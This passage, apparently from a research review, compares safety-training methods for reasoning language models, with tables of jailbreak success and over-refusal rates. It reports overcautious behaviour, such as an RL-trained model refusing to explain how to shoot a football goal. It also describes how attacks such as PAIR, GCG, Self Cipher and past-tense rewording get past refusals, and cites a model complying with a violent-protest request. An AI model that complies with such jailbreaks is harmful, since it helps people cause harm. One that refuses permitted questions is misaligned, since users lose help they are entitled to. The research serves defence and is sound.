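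Removing STAR-1's reasoning had reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's safety most on WildJailbreak. If reasoning about policy were responsible for the medium-score set's lead over SafeChain, one would therefore expect that model's lead to be at least as large on WildJailbreak's disguised requests as on StrongREJECT. It was 10.4 points on WildJailbreak and 26.5 on StrongREJECT. SafeChain has an advantage on WildJailbreak because its prompts come from there, but the teacher models show a similar pattern. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the full R1 was much safer than the 70-billion-parameter model on StrongREJECT (84.7% against 55.3%) and slightly less safe on WildJailbreak (62.8% against 67.2%).

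The same pattern appears in newer models. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, trained several sizes of Qwen3 on each dataset. At 4 billion parameters, the STAR-1 version gave harmful responses to 5.8% of StrongREJECT prompts and the SafeChain version to 41.2%. On WildJailbreak the rates were much closer, at 35.2% and 39.7%. They also measured over-refusal, which the original comparison omitted. The STAR-1 version refused 6.8% of XSTest's safe questions and the SafeChain version 2.0%. At 0.6 billion parameters, the rates were 22.4% and zero.

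### Detailed rules or simple rules with cases

A better test is to keep the requests fixed and rewrite the rules, as *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* does with 500 harmful requests from one dataset. In one version of the training data, the reasoning refers to detailed codes for twelve kinds of hazard, each with objectives, rules, defaults and style guidance. In another, it refers to a very short code about respecting social norms and the law, along with example cases for the hazard.

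The idea comes from the difference between statutes and precedents in law. The paper gives the example of an instructor who hosts a simple website that students must attack for class. A model following a rule against helping with cyberattacks would refuse to help, but it could learn from a precedent that the setting matters.

The researchers trained Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, which answers directly. They used SFT without RL and added no rules to the prompt at test time. These are the attack success rates on StrongREJECT requests under two jailbreak methods, PAIR and PAP.

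| Training data | Llama, PAIR | Llama, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Direct refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Reasoning over detailed codes | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Reasoning over simple codes and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Simple codes with cases did better than detailed codes in all four columns. The detailed codes achieved 46% to 76% of the reduction that the cases did. The gap is convincing for Llama under PAIR and for Deepthought under PAP, but the 1.3-point gap between the two Deepthought versions under PAIR is no larger than the variation between repeated training runs. On plain requests, the detailed codes cut Deepthought's attack success rate from 6.2% to 2.9% but raised Llama's from 0.6% to 1.8%. With cases, both models had a rate of 0.3%.

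Detailed codes also reduced helpfulness more than cases did. Both kinds of reasoning made the models answer fewer of XSTest's safe questions, but with cases the share answered fell only from 88.0% to 85.2% for Llama and from 88.8% to 86.6% for Deepthought. Direct refusals resisted jailbreaks best in three of the four columns, but they reduced helpfulness significantly.

The paper concludes that illustrative cases are preferable to long lists of rules. That is plausible, but the improvement could come from either the shorter rules or the added cases. No version combined detailed codes with cases, and none reasoned about safety without a code. The case-based data also included some direct refusals without reasoning. Direct refusals alone made both models much harder to jailbreak, so these could explain part of the advantage.

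The full method, case-augmented deliberative alignment, replaces SFT with RL on the model's own reasoning. Every training request is harmful, so the reward is simple: −1 for complying, 0 for refusing without reasoning, and 1 for refusing after some reasoning. A penalty keeps the model from drifting far from the original. The codes and cases are in the prompt while the model generates its reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning applies them correctly.

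With this reward, the attack success rate fell to 20.4% under PAIR and 8.1% under PAP for Llama, and to 76.2% and 23.0% for Deepthought. Llama also answered 89.1% of XSTest's safe questions and Deepthought 91.2%, both higher than before any safety training. All three outcomes can therefore improve without a judge that compares each answer with a detailed specification. No version combined RL with the detailed codes, so it is unknown whether such a judge would have done better.

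### Guidelines on how to think

The specifications described so far list the requests a model should refuse. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead wrote general advice on how to think about any request. Their basic guidelines have three parts. The model should break the problem into steps and consider several angles (reasoning patterns). It should then review those steps and give each a safety score from 0 to 1 (self-reflection). Before answering, it should look up the lowest score and refuse if that score is too low (self-refinement).

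GPT-4o wrote reasoning and answers with the guidelines in its prompt. One model then checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines, and another checked that the answer was a refusal. As in deliberative alignment, the researchers deleted the guidelines from the prompts before supervised fine-tuning. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 on harmful requests mixed with a larger number of ordinary ones.

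The ablation added the guidelines one part at a time, using 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests. The Jailbreak Chat test uses popular jailbreak templates from the internet. The Self Cipher test uses a role-play that presents the conversation as if it were in code and includes examples of harmful answers. Each test has 200 prompts.

| Training of the 8B model | Plain requests | Jailbreak Chat | Self Cipher |
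|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only, no guidelines or reasoning | 7.5% | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning patterns | 2.0% | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| Reasoning patterns and self-reflection | 1.0% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| All three parts | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

The only version without guidelines also has no reasoning, so the change from the first row to the second combines the effects of both. That change accounts for 96% of the total improvement on Self Cipher but only 6% on Jailbreak Chat. The later rows are more informative about the guidelines because the model reasons in all of them. On Jailbreak Chat, self-reflection removed 19 points and self-refinement another 6.5.

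Sample responses to one Jailbreak Chat prompt, which asked for help planning a violent protest, suggest why. With reasoning patterns alone, the model called the request concerning but complied because the template required two answers. With self-reflection, it gave its own draft a safety score of 0.0 and still complied. The version with self-refinement gave a lowest score of 0.3 and refused. In these samples, the model refused only when the training data had also shown it what to do about the harm it recognized. However, each added guideline also makes the reasoning longer.

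A second experiment added guidelines on content, such as the user's intent, the role the model should play and cultural sensitivity. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on data from three teachers, each with and without the extra guidelines. The Past Tense attack rewrites a harmful request as a question about history, and the persuasive attack surrounds it with a fictional scenario or an argument.

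| Teacher and guidelines | Plain | Jailbreak Chat | Self Cipher | Past Tense | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o, extra | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 12.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, basic | 2.5% | 17.5% | 2.5% | 43.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, extra | 0.0% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 32.0% | 52.0% |
| R1 Qwen 32B, basic | 18.0% | 37.0% | 26.5% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
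| R1 Qwen 32B, extra | 2.0% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 34.0% | 42.0% |

This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the written guidelines, because the teacher, the base model and the source of the requests stay the same, and the model learns to reason either way. Averaged over the five tests, the extra guidelines lowered the attack success rate by 4.3 points with GPT-4o as the teacher, 8.0 with Qwen2.5 and 26.1 with the R1 model. They helped most with the teacher whose data was worst before they were added. A capable teacher may already consider the user's intent without a reminder, so written guidance may partly substitute for the teacher's own judgement. The persuasive attack has only 50 prompts, so its 14-point drop with GPT-4o amounts to seven responses.

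Wang, Qin and colleagues argue that models already know enough about safety from pretraining and that training on bare refusals fails to bring this knowledge out. To support this, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the refusal-trained 8-billion-parameter model and counted an attack as a failure if any response was safe. On Jailbreak Chat, the attack success rate for the larger refusal-trained version fell from 45.5% with a single response to 5.0% with 64. Requiring only one safe response in 64 is a lenient standard, but the result shows that the model could produce safe answers. On this view, guidelines don't teach a model new facts about harm, and a fairly general text may do as well as a detailed policy.

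Over-refusal testing covered the finished model but not the ablated ones. On XSTest, where a higher score means less over-refusal, an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model scored 95% before the safety training and 92% after it.

### Guidelines that the model writes itself

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Defense*, go further and have the model write its own specification. Their method, SGASA, starts with only ten prompts from a jailbreak dataset, five harmful and five harmless but similar in form. The model compares them and writes guidelines for telling the two kinds apart and responding to each. The method keeps only guidelines that lead the model to refuse the harmful examples and answer the harmless ones. For one dataset of harmful requests disguised as lesson plans, the model wrote that an educational tone can hide criminal intent.

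The model then writes about 5,000 similar prompts and answers each with one of the guidelines in the prompt. Training starts with SFT on 500 of these answers, with the guidelines removed from the prompt, and continues with DPO, a form of preference training, on 200 pairs. The baseline, Self-Align, uses no guidelines and trains the model on its own highest-rated answers. The results below are for 210 harmful and 210 harmless disguised prompts from WildJailbreak.

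| Version | Safety rate, Qwen 7B | Over-refusal, Qwen 7B | Safety rate, Llama 8B | Over-refusal, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original R1 model | 42.4% | 5.7% | 54.3% | 1.0% |
| SFT without guidelines | 42.9% | 4.8% | 54.3% | 3.3% |
| SFT with guidelines | 73.8% | 14.3% | 89.0% | 16.2% |
| SFT and DPO with guidelines | 76.7% | 7.6% | 90.0% | 13.5% |

Without guidelines, SFT kept 2% of the safety gain for the Qwen model and none for the Llama model. No other experiment makes the specification look so important, but this comparison also changes how the data is filtered. SGASA keeps only refusals for harmful prompts, and Self-Align has no such filter. A model that often complies with jailbreaks will produce many harmful answers, and training it on the ones it prefers can hardly make it safer. A fair baseline would apply the same refusal filter to answers the model wrote without guidelines.

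The result also depends on the attack. On MathPrompt, which rewrites harmful requests as symbolic mathematics, SFT without guidelines kept 57% of the safety gain for Qwen and 104% for Llama. This SFT caused almost no over-refusal, compared with about 16% when the data came from guidelines. Adding DPO made the guideline versions clearly safer on this test, with safety rates of 88.0% and 92.7%.

These guidelines can contain only what the model already knew or could work out from ten examples. If they help, the benefit comes from stating that knowledge and having the model apply it, which fits the argument about pretraining in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*. After training, the Llama model reasons about "the safety guidelines provided" even though its prompt no longer contains any.

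### A one-line instruction to refuse

In ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues reduce the specification to a short instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes its own reasoning and refusal. Lee and colleagues use Llama Guard to remove unsafe responses, then train the model with SFT on the rest, leaving out the instruction. The model answers harmless prompts as usual. ThinkSafe uses the same prompts as SafeChain, so the two methods differ in which model answers them and what instruction it receives.

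The first three columns give the share of harmful responses, and the last gives over-refusal.

| Model and training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, original | 68.4% | 66.5% | 52.8% | 5.2% |
| SafeChain | 58.6% | 72.8% | 49.6% | 0.0% |
| STAR-1 | 56.6% | 38.0% | 50.6% | 22.4% |
| ThinkSafe | 40.4% | 33.9% | 38.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, original | 52.7% | 36.1% | 51.1% | 1.2% |
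| SafeChain | 47.3% | 57.5% | 43.9% | 1.6% |
| STAR-1 | 37.4% | 7.7% | 46.6% | 10.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 28.7% | 9.6% | 29.2% | 2.0% |

ThinkSafe was safer than STAR-1 in five of the six comparisons on harmful requests and refused far fewer harmless ones. It needed neither a detailed policy nor a strong teacher to do this. The policy may still have helped STAR-1, because ThinkSafe used many more prompts, and more than half of its SafeChain prompts are harmless. Lee and colleagues also trained all the models with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, whereas the STAR-1 team had updated the whole model.

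The instruction itself does seem to help. When Lee and colleagues instead let the model answer harmful prompts without it and merely filtered out the unsafe responses, the trained model was less safe overall. They explain this with a result about the distance between two distributions of responses. Let *p* be the model's usual distribution of responses to a prompt, α the share of them that the filter accepts, and *p*⁺ the distribution of the accepted ones. For any training target *r* that contains only accepted responses,

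$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term on the right is the same for every safe target, and the second is zero only when *r* equals *p*⁺. Training on the model's own safe responses therefore requires the smallest possible change, but a model that rarely refuses will produce too few of them. Instructing the model to refuse produces more of them, but may change which safe responses are common.

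Suppose a model gives two safe responses to a prompt, one 6% of the time and the other 4%. If the instruction raises these to 54% and 36%, the split between them is still 60 to 40, so the target is unchanged and the second term is 0. If it raises them to 20% and 70%, the split becomes 22 to 78 and the second term is about 0.3. A long policy that tells the model to cite its sections would probably cause a larger shift than a one-line instruction, because it favours responses that the model would seldom write unprompted. Lee and colleagues didn't test such a policy. A small shift also mainly predicts that a model will keep its other abilities, not that it will be safe.

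The ThinkSafe paper also compares its method with GRPO, an RL method in which the model keeps generating new responses throughout training. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, ThinkSafe training led to safer responses and about equally good reasoning, and it took about a seventh of the time, including data generation. A test on one small model can't settle whether RL is worth the extra time, but it does show that training on a fixed set of filtered responses can compete with RL.

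### Supplying the specification by other routes

A developer can also introduce the specification before fine-tuning. Anthropic's work on model spec midtraining (2026) does this in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and compares the result with fine-tuning baselines with and without CoT. It measures behaviour around self-preservation. This is relevant to whether a specification can shape behaviour in general, but the work reports no figures for refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal or jailbreaks.

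The simplest approach is to put the rules in the prompt at deployment and skip further safety training. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* tested this on three models, prompting each to reason over either the detailed codes or the simple codes with cases before answering. Each cell gives the attack success rate under PAIR, then under PAP.

| Model | No safety prompt | Detailed codes | Simple codes and cases |
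|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.4% / 19.4% | 78.3% / 62.3% | 72.2% / 55.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 33.6% / 39.3% | 58.5% / 51.1% | 55.2% / 38.8% |
| Deepthought-8B | 84.0% / 48.7% | 55.8% / 26.9% | 48.4% / 19.8% |

The codes made the reasoning model much harder to jailbreak and the two Llama models much easier. The paper suggests that a long list of hazards draws a model's attention away from hazards not on the list. This may explain why the detailed codes did worse than the cases in every cell, but it can't explain most of the Llama models' increased vulnerability. Under PAIR, the attack success rate against the smaller Llama model rose by 28 points with the simple codes and by another 6 with the detailed ones. The instruction to reason before answering may have done more harm than the length of the rules, since these chat models normally answer at once.

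The detailed codes reduced helpfulness on harmless requests for all three models. For example, one XSTest question asks how to eliminate jobs at a company, and the paper suggests that rules about harm lead a model to give too much weight to the word "eliminate". The loss in helpfulness was much smaller when the researchers trained the models on reasoning about the codes instead of putting the codes in the prompt.

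*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* tests all four combinations of reasoning and a written rule, which is rare in this literature. After seeing that most successful PAIR attacks relied on invented roles or scenarios, Wang, Qin and colleagues added a guideline about role awareness to the prompt, both for models trained on bare refusals and for models trained to reason with guidelines. The table gives attack success rates under PAIR.

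| Model and training | Without the new guideline | With the new guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, refusals only | 96% | 96% |
| 8B, reasoning with guidelines | 68% | 14% |
| 70B, refusals only | 94% | 84% |
| 70B, reasoning with guidelines | 58% | 4% |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the new guideline made no difference without reasoning and removed 54 points with it. Reasoning removed 28 points without the new guideline and 82 with it. The interaction is 54 points, so the two are complements here, and dropping either would lose much of the benefit. The larger model shows the same pattern, with an interaction of 44 points. The test favours the guideline, because the researchers wrote it in response to the same attack they then measured. The test has 50 harmful tasks, and there are no results on harmless requests, so it is unknown whether the guideline also made the models suspicious of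 harmless role-play.

In *Self-Guided Defense*, putting the self-written guidelines in the prompt, without further training, also made the R1 models safer. The safety rate on WildJailbreak rose from 42.4% to 59.5% for Qwen and from 54.3% to 80.5% for Llama, while over-refusal rose to about 10%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tried prompts with two worked examples instead of guidelines, one of a harmful request and one of a harmless one. These raised both models' safety rate to 82.4%, but over-refusal to about 35%. Cases therefore do not always cause less over-refusal than rules. Two examples alone teach a model much less about which requests to refuse than cases that come with a short code and an instruction to reason.

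Results differ across studies on whether training a model on the rules works better than putting them in the prompt. For both R1 models, SFT on answers written with the guidelines was safer than putting the guidelines in the prompt, but it also caused more over-refusal on WildJailbreak. Prompting worked better for Deepthought, whose attack success rate under PAIR was 55.8% with the detailed codes in its prompt and 79.9% after training on 500 examples of reasoning about those codes. Such a small set may teach a model to sound as if it were consulting rules without teaching it the rules. OpenAI trained its models on far more than the prompts of a single small dataset.

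## Skipping reinforcement learning or relying on it alone

In SFT, the loss falls whenever the model reproduces the example reasoning, whether or not that reasoning affects the decision. RL in deliberative alignment reinforces a line of reasoning only when a good answer follows it.

OpenAI gave no figures for its comparison of SFT and RL, but four open studies give figures for theirs. OpenAI's judge receives a written safety specification, but the judges in these studies did not, so the studies test RL in general rather than OpenAI's version of it.

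### How RL learns from a group of responses

Most of these studies use GRPO or a close variant. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, often eight, and a judge gives each one a reward $r_i$. The method then compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight responses to a harmful request are refusals with a reward of 1, and the other six comply and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each refusal has an advantage of 1.73 and each compliant response has an advantage of −0.58. The advantage applies to every token of a response, including the CoT.

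If all eight responses comply, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, write the chance of a useful group as

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1 - p)^G$$

where $p$ is the probability of a safe response and $G$ the size of the group. With groups of eight, a model that responds safely 1% of the time produces a mixed group for only 8% of prompts. At 20% it does so for 83%. When Chen and colleagues applied plain GRPO to Qwen3 and R1 models, half of the groups were entirely unsafe. On the hardest prompts the unsafe responses stayed frequent and became more varied, which they attribute to a term in the training objective that encourages variety even when the reward gives no direction.

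A short round of SFT before RL, often called a warm start, can raise $p$ enough for RL to work. It can also help for reasons unrelated to the examples' content. Outside safety training, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that GRPO alone reached 35.0% accuracy, while GRPO after SFT on eight corrupted examples reached 69.3%. Those examples were useful only for their format.

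### A reward with and without helpfulness

The GPT-5 reward of Yuan and colleagues, the product of a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, covers both goals:

$$r = s \times h$$

Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, and the judge is slightly wary of the word "kill". These scores are invented.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward from safety alone | Reward from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
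| Refusal | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Full answer | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

In a group with two refusals and two full answers, the safety-only reward gives each refusal an advantage of +1 and each answer −1. Using both reward terms reverses the signs. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a reward difference of 0.02 pushes the model towards refusal as hard as a difference of 0.78 pushes it towards answering. Refusals also score higher on harmful prompts, so a model trained on safety alone maximizes its reward by refusing everything.

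*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TARS, a training method built around a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Early runs trained the model with RL using only harmful prompts and a safety reward. The average reward rose to 0.9993 while the responses became much shorter. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, the resulting model reasoned that instructions might lead to injuries and declined to give any. In the extreme case, where the warm start had included some examples with empty reasoning sections, the model stopped reasoning altogether and refused the football question in one sentence.

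This outcome isn't inevitable, since the RL step of case-augmented deliberative alignment also used only harmful requests and yet left its models answering more of XSTest's safe questions. Kim and colleagues solved the problem by adding other prompts and rewarding them differently:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} \times \begin{cases} r_{\text{safe}} & \text{if the prompt is harmful} \\ r_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

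The format term is 1 if the response has a properly marked thinking section and 0 otherwise. For $r_{\text{safe}}$, OpenAI's Moderation API scores the answer on topics such as harassment and violence. If the highest score is below 0.1, $r_{\text{safe}}$ is 1; otherwise it is 1 minus that score. The helpfulness term comes from GRM, an open model of general human preferences. Neither the API nor GRM is given the reasoning or a written specification.

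Half of the added prompts were ordinary requests. The other half came from OR-Bench and only looked harmful, such as a request for a tutorial on making a clearly labelled parody account. These ambiguous prompts reduced refusals while maintaining safety. Using GRM to score the harmful prompts as well gave a similar trade-off between safety and refusal, but over a narrower range.

### SFT and RL on the same prompts

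TARS begins with deliberately light training before RL. Kim and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write four responses to each of 1,000 harmful prompts, then trained the model on about 3,600 of these responses for three epochs (passes through the data) at a low learning rate. The responses didn't have to be perfectly safe, because they were meant to give RL varied reasoning to select from. Starting RL from a more heavily trained model led to a worse trade-off.

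Kim and colleagues trained the same warm-started model on the same 2,000 prompts with either RL or a further round of SFT. To match the compute, they had R1 write eight responses per prompt for SFT, the same number that the model wrote during RL. They repeated the comparison with harmful prompts making up between 10% and 90% of the mixture. They measured safety as the share of HarmBench requests that the model resisted under four attacks, and over-refusal with XSTest. RL had the better trade-off between safety and over-refusal throughout, while SFT's safety hardly changed as the share of harmful prompts grew.

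With equal numbers of harmful and other prompts, the RL model resisted 94.5% of PAIR attacks and the SFT model resisted 73.0%. Under GCG, which uses the model's internal gradients to find a string of characters that triggers compliance, the RL model resisted 92.8% of attacks and the SFT model 82.7%. These percentages cover only responses with a properly closed thinking section. GCG prevented the RL model from closing that section in 31% of cases and the SFT model in 8%, but the RL model also resisted more often than the SFT model in those responses.

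Training appears to have damaged the SFT model. It scored 10% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 61% for the original model and 69% for TARS. Kim and colleagues had used a learning rate ten times the warm start's, and they describe no safety filter on R1's responses in the main comparison. SFT still didn't reach high safety when they lowered the rate and kept only the best 8 of 16 responses. But even the lower rate was more than three times the warm start's, and they note that SFT's results depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of examples. The size of RL's lead in this study is therefore uncertain.

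*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) used a stronger SFT baseline. It trained reasoning models with SFT on the full STAR-1 examples and, separately, with RL on the same prompts without a warm start. It also tested SFT on SafeChain and on R2D-R1, another safety reasoning dataset. AttaQ uses a preference model to score responses to adversarial questions from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests in 314 risk categories. The last two columns give accuracy on graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

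| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 7B, original | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5% | 39.6% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5% | 42.6% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| RL on STAR-1's prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
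| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0% | 67.6% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| RL on STAR-1's prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

For the R1 model, SFT on STAR-1 achieved 95% of RL's gain on AttaQ and 83% on AIR-Bench. For Qwen3, it achieved just over 60% on both. Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT gives inconsistent safety and damages reasoning ability. That is true of SafeChain and R2D-R1, which lowered Qwen3's AIME24 score by 7 and 14 points. It is hardly true of STAR-1, where the only clear drop was 1.7 points on GPQA-Diamond for the R1 model. On the same test, Qwen3 did slightly better after SFT on STAR-1 than after RL. The choice of SFT data mattered much more than the choice between SFT on good data and RL.

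RL's small lead shows that a model can at least match policy-based SFT on these tests without being given the policies. The STAR-1 examples contain reasoning about written policies, but the RL model got no policy, and its judge was a general preference model that scored both the reasoning and the answer. The comparison doesn't equalize compute, however, since SFT ran for five epochs and RL for 500 episodes.

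Jia and colleagues measured only one of the three outcomes, how models respond to harmful requests. They didn't test over-refusal, and AIR-Bench counts every refusal as a success. They acknowledge that they ran no targeted jailbreaks.

Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain each model was about what to write at words such as "wait" and "but" in the CoT. On AttaQ prompts, average uncertainty fell from 0.24 in the original R1 model to 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL. On mathematics, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT and was 3.00 after RL. They take this as evidence that RL cuts off unsafe lines of thought but preserves useful exploration. The mathematics figures fit that view, but SFT had already produced four fifths of the drop on AttaQ prompts.

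### Reasoning during RL

Kim and colleagues trained a version of TARS without reasoning, removing it from both the warm start and the RL stage while keeping the prompts and rewards the same. This version had a worse trade-off than TARS at every mixture of prompts, so reasoning improved jailbreak resistance and reduced over-refusal when RL was held fixed. Averaged over the four attacks, RL without reasoning beat SFT with reasoning. They did not include a version with SFT and no reasoning, which would have shown whether RL and reasoning substitute for or complement each other.

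RL without reasoning was safer than SFT with reasoning under PAIR but less safe under GCG. The design of the GCG test probably contributed to this reversal. Optimizing the attack against an answer that follows hundreds of tokens of reasoning would have taken too much compute, so Kim and colleagues aimed it at the start of the thinking section. A reasoning model could therefore write something harmful there and still refuse in its answer, which was the only part that counted, while a model without reasoning had no separate thinking section before its answer.

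Training with reasoning may also have changed how the model represents a prompt. Kim and colleagues projected the models' representations of GCG attacks and XSTest's safe questions, taken before any reasoning was generated, onto two dimensions. The margin between the two groups was 2.21 for TARS, 0.88 for RL without reasoning and 1.03 for SFT with reasoning. If the difference is real, training with reasoning helps even before the model generates any text. But the evidence is weak, because a two-dimensional projection can badly distort distances.

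During RL on its own outputs, a model that usually starts its reasoning well gets little practice in recovering from a bad start. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Smith and colleagues (2026) first measured how much a bad start matters. They made the 32-billion-parameter R1 model continue from the first 200 words of reasoning by the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, and the larger model's safety rate on StrongREJECT fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that the opening of a CoT largely determines how the rest goes, and it shows that changing the opening can change whether the response is safe.

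Their method, RECAP, adds such flawed openings to RL. For half of the safety prompts, the model has to continue from up to 500 words of reasoning that another model wrote. This opening leans towards complying if the prompt is harmful and towards refusing if it is harmless. Rewards depend only on the final answer, so the model can earn a high reward only by abandoning the reasoning it was given.

Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with plain RL and SFT on the same 5,000 prompts, made up of 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 likely to provoke needless refusals and 3,000 mathematics problems. A guard model from IBM supplied the safety reward. For harmless prompts, a Llama model used a three-line rubric that gives 0 for refusing, 0.5 for unclear cases and 1 for complying. That rubric is the closest thing to a specification in the RL stage. RECAP and plain RL use similar amounts of training compute,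 but RL generates 16 responses per prompt, and the study doesn't match compute between RL and SFT. The first four columns give safety rates.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, flawed opening | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS | XSTest safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Llama 8B, original | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 60.8% | 90.4% |
| SFT | 73.5% | 57.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 80.0% |
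| Plain RL | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 86.8% | 91.9% |
| R1 Qwen 14B, original | 68.7% | 49.2% | 34.4% | 57.9% | 96.0% |
| SFT | 85.4% | 59.1% | 70.0% | 74.5% | 90.0% |
| Plain RL | 99.0% | 80.5% | 77.6% | 67.9% | 96.8% |
| RECAP | 99.0% | 98.1% | 91.7% | 80.2% | 96.8% |

Plain RL was much better than SFT on StrongREJECT's direct requests, slightly to moderately better on WildJailbreak, and worse on FORTRESS. On over-refusal, RL did better than SFT for the Qwen model and about the same for the Llama model. RECAP was best or tied for best throughout, even on the tests without a flawed opening.

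An ablation helps explain why. When Peng and colleagues replaced the flawed openings with safe reasoning from STAR-1, the model ended up less safe than one trained with plain RL. A good opening almost guarantees a safe answer, so the model can get the reward without learning to produce such reasoning itself. SFT on the same text would at least have taught the model to write it, but in RL, good reasoning helps only if the model has to produce it.

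RECAP models also reconsidered their reasoning more often. GPT-4o found self-reflection in 74.2% of the Qwen model's CoTs on WildJailbreak, compared with 43.9% after plain RL. But better reasoning can't explain all of RECAP's robustness. In another test, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire CoT with flawed reasoning, so the models couldn't correct it before answering. The RECAP models still answered safely 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after plain RL. They had evidently also learned to give safe answers that contradict their reasoning. This helps against an attacker who can write into the CoT, but it also makes their CoTs less reliable for predicting what they will do.

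### Whether easy tests hide the gain from RL

STAR-1 showed that SFT on about 1,000 examples can bring a model close to the maximum score on common tests. If SFT already blocks nearly everything in a test, RL has little room to improve the score.

The best evidence that this happens comes from *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2026), in which Cao, Xu and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen chat models to use their thinking section to summarize the answer they would give and check that summary against safety policies before answering or refusing. The idea is that a jailbreak may disguise a harmful request, but the answer will reveal the harm.

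The SFT version, ReSA-SFT, was trained on 80,426 examples. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the relevant policies in its prompt wrote the safety checks in those examples. The RL version, ReSA-RL, used the same prompts without the example responses. Its instructions described the format and mentioned safety policies but didn't list them. Llama Guard judged both the final answer and the summary, so the reward covered part of the reasoning, and another model penalized refusals of harmless prompts. RL used far more compute than SFT. SFT went through the data twice, while RL went through it ten times and generated eight responses per prompt each time, about 6.4 million in all.

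The table uses StrongREJECT requests, asked plainly, under PAIR, and under TAP, an attack that searches through a tree of possible rewordings. The safety rates come from the HarmBench classifier. The last column covers harmless WildJailbreak prompts that look like jailbreaks.

| Model and training | Safe, plain | Safe, PAIR | Safe, TAP | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, disguised harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
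| Llama 8B, original | 98.7% | 58.2% | 49.5% | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| ReSA-SFT | 98.7% | 90.1% | 89.1% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| ReSA-RL | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 7B, original | 97.1% | 32.9% | 26.5% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| ReSA-SFT | 98.4% | 92.0% | 90.1% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| ReSA-RL | 99.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 0.4% | 11.2% |

On plain requests, the Llama model failed 4 of 313 times after SFT and once after RL, a difference that could easily be chance. Under PAIR, it failed 31 times after SFT and once after RL, so testing only plain requests would have missed the benefit of RL.

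The size of RL's advantage also depends on the judge. For the Llama model under PAIR, RL beat SFT by 27 points when judged by Llama Guard, which also supplied the training reward. The lead was 21 points with a classifier trained on StrongREJECT scores and 10 with the HarmBench classifier. The order is the same for the Qwen model. The models probably learned some behaviors during RL that Llama Guard in particular scores well, but RL's advantage is still sizeable with the judges not used in training.

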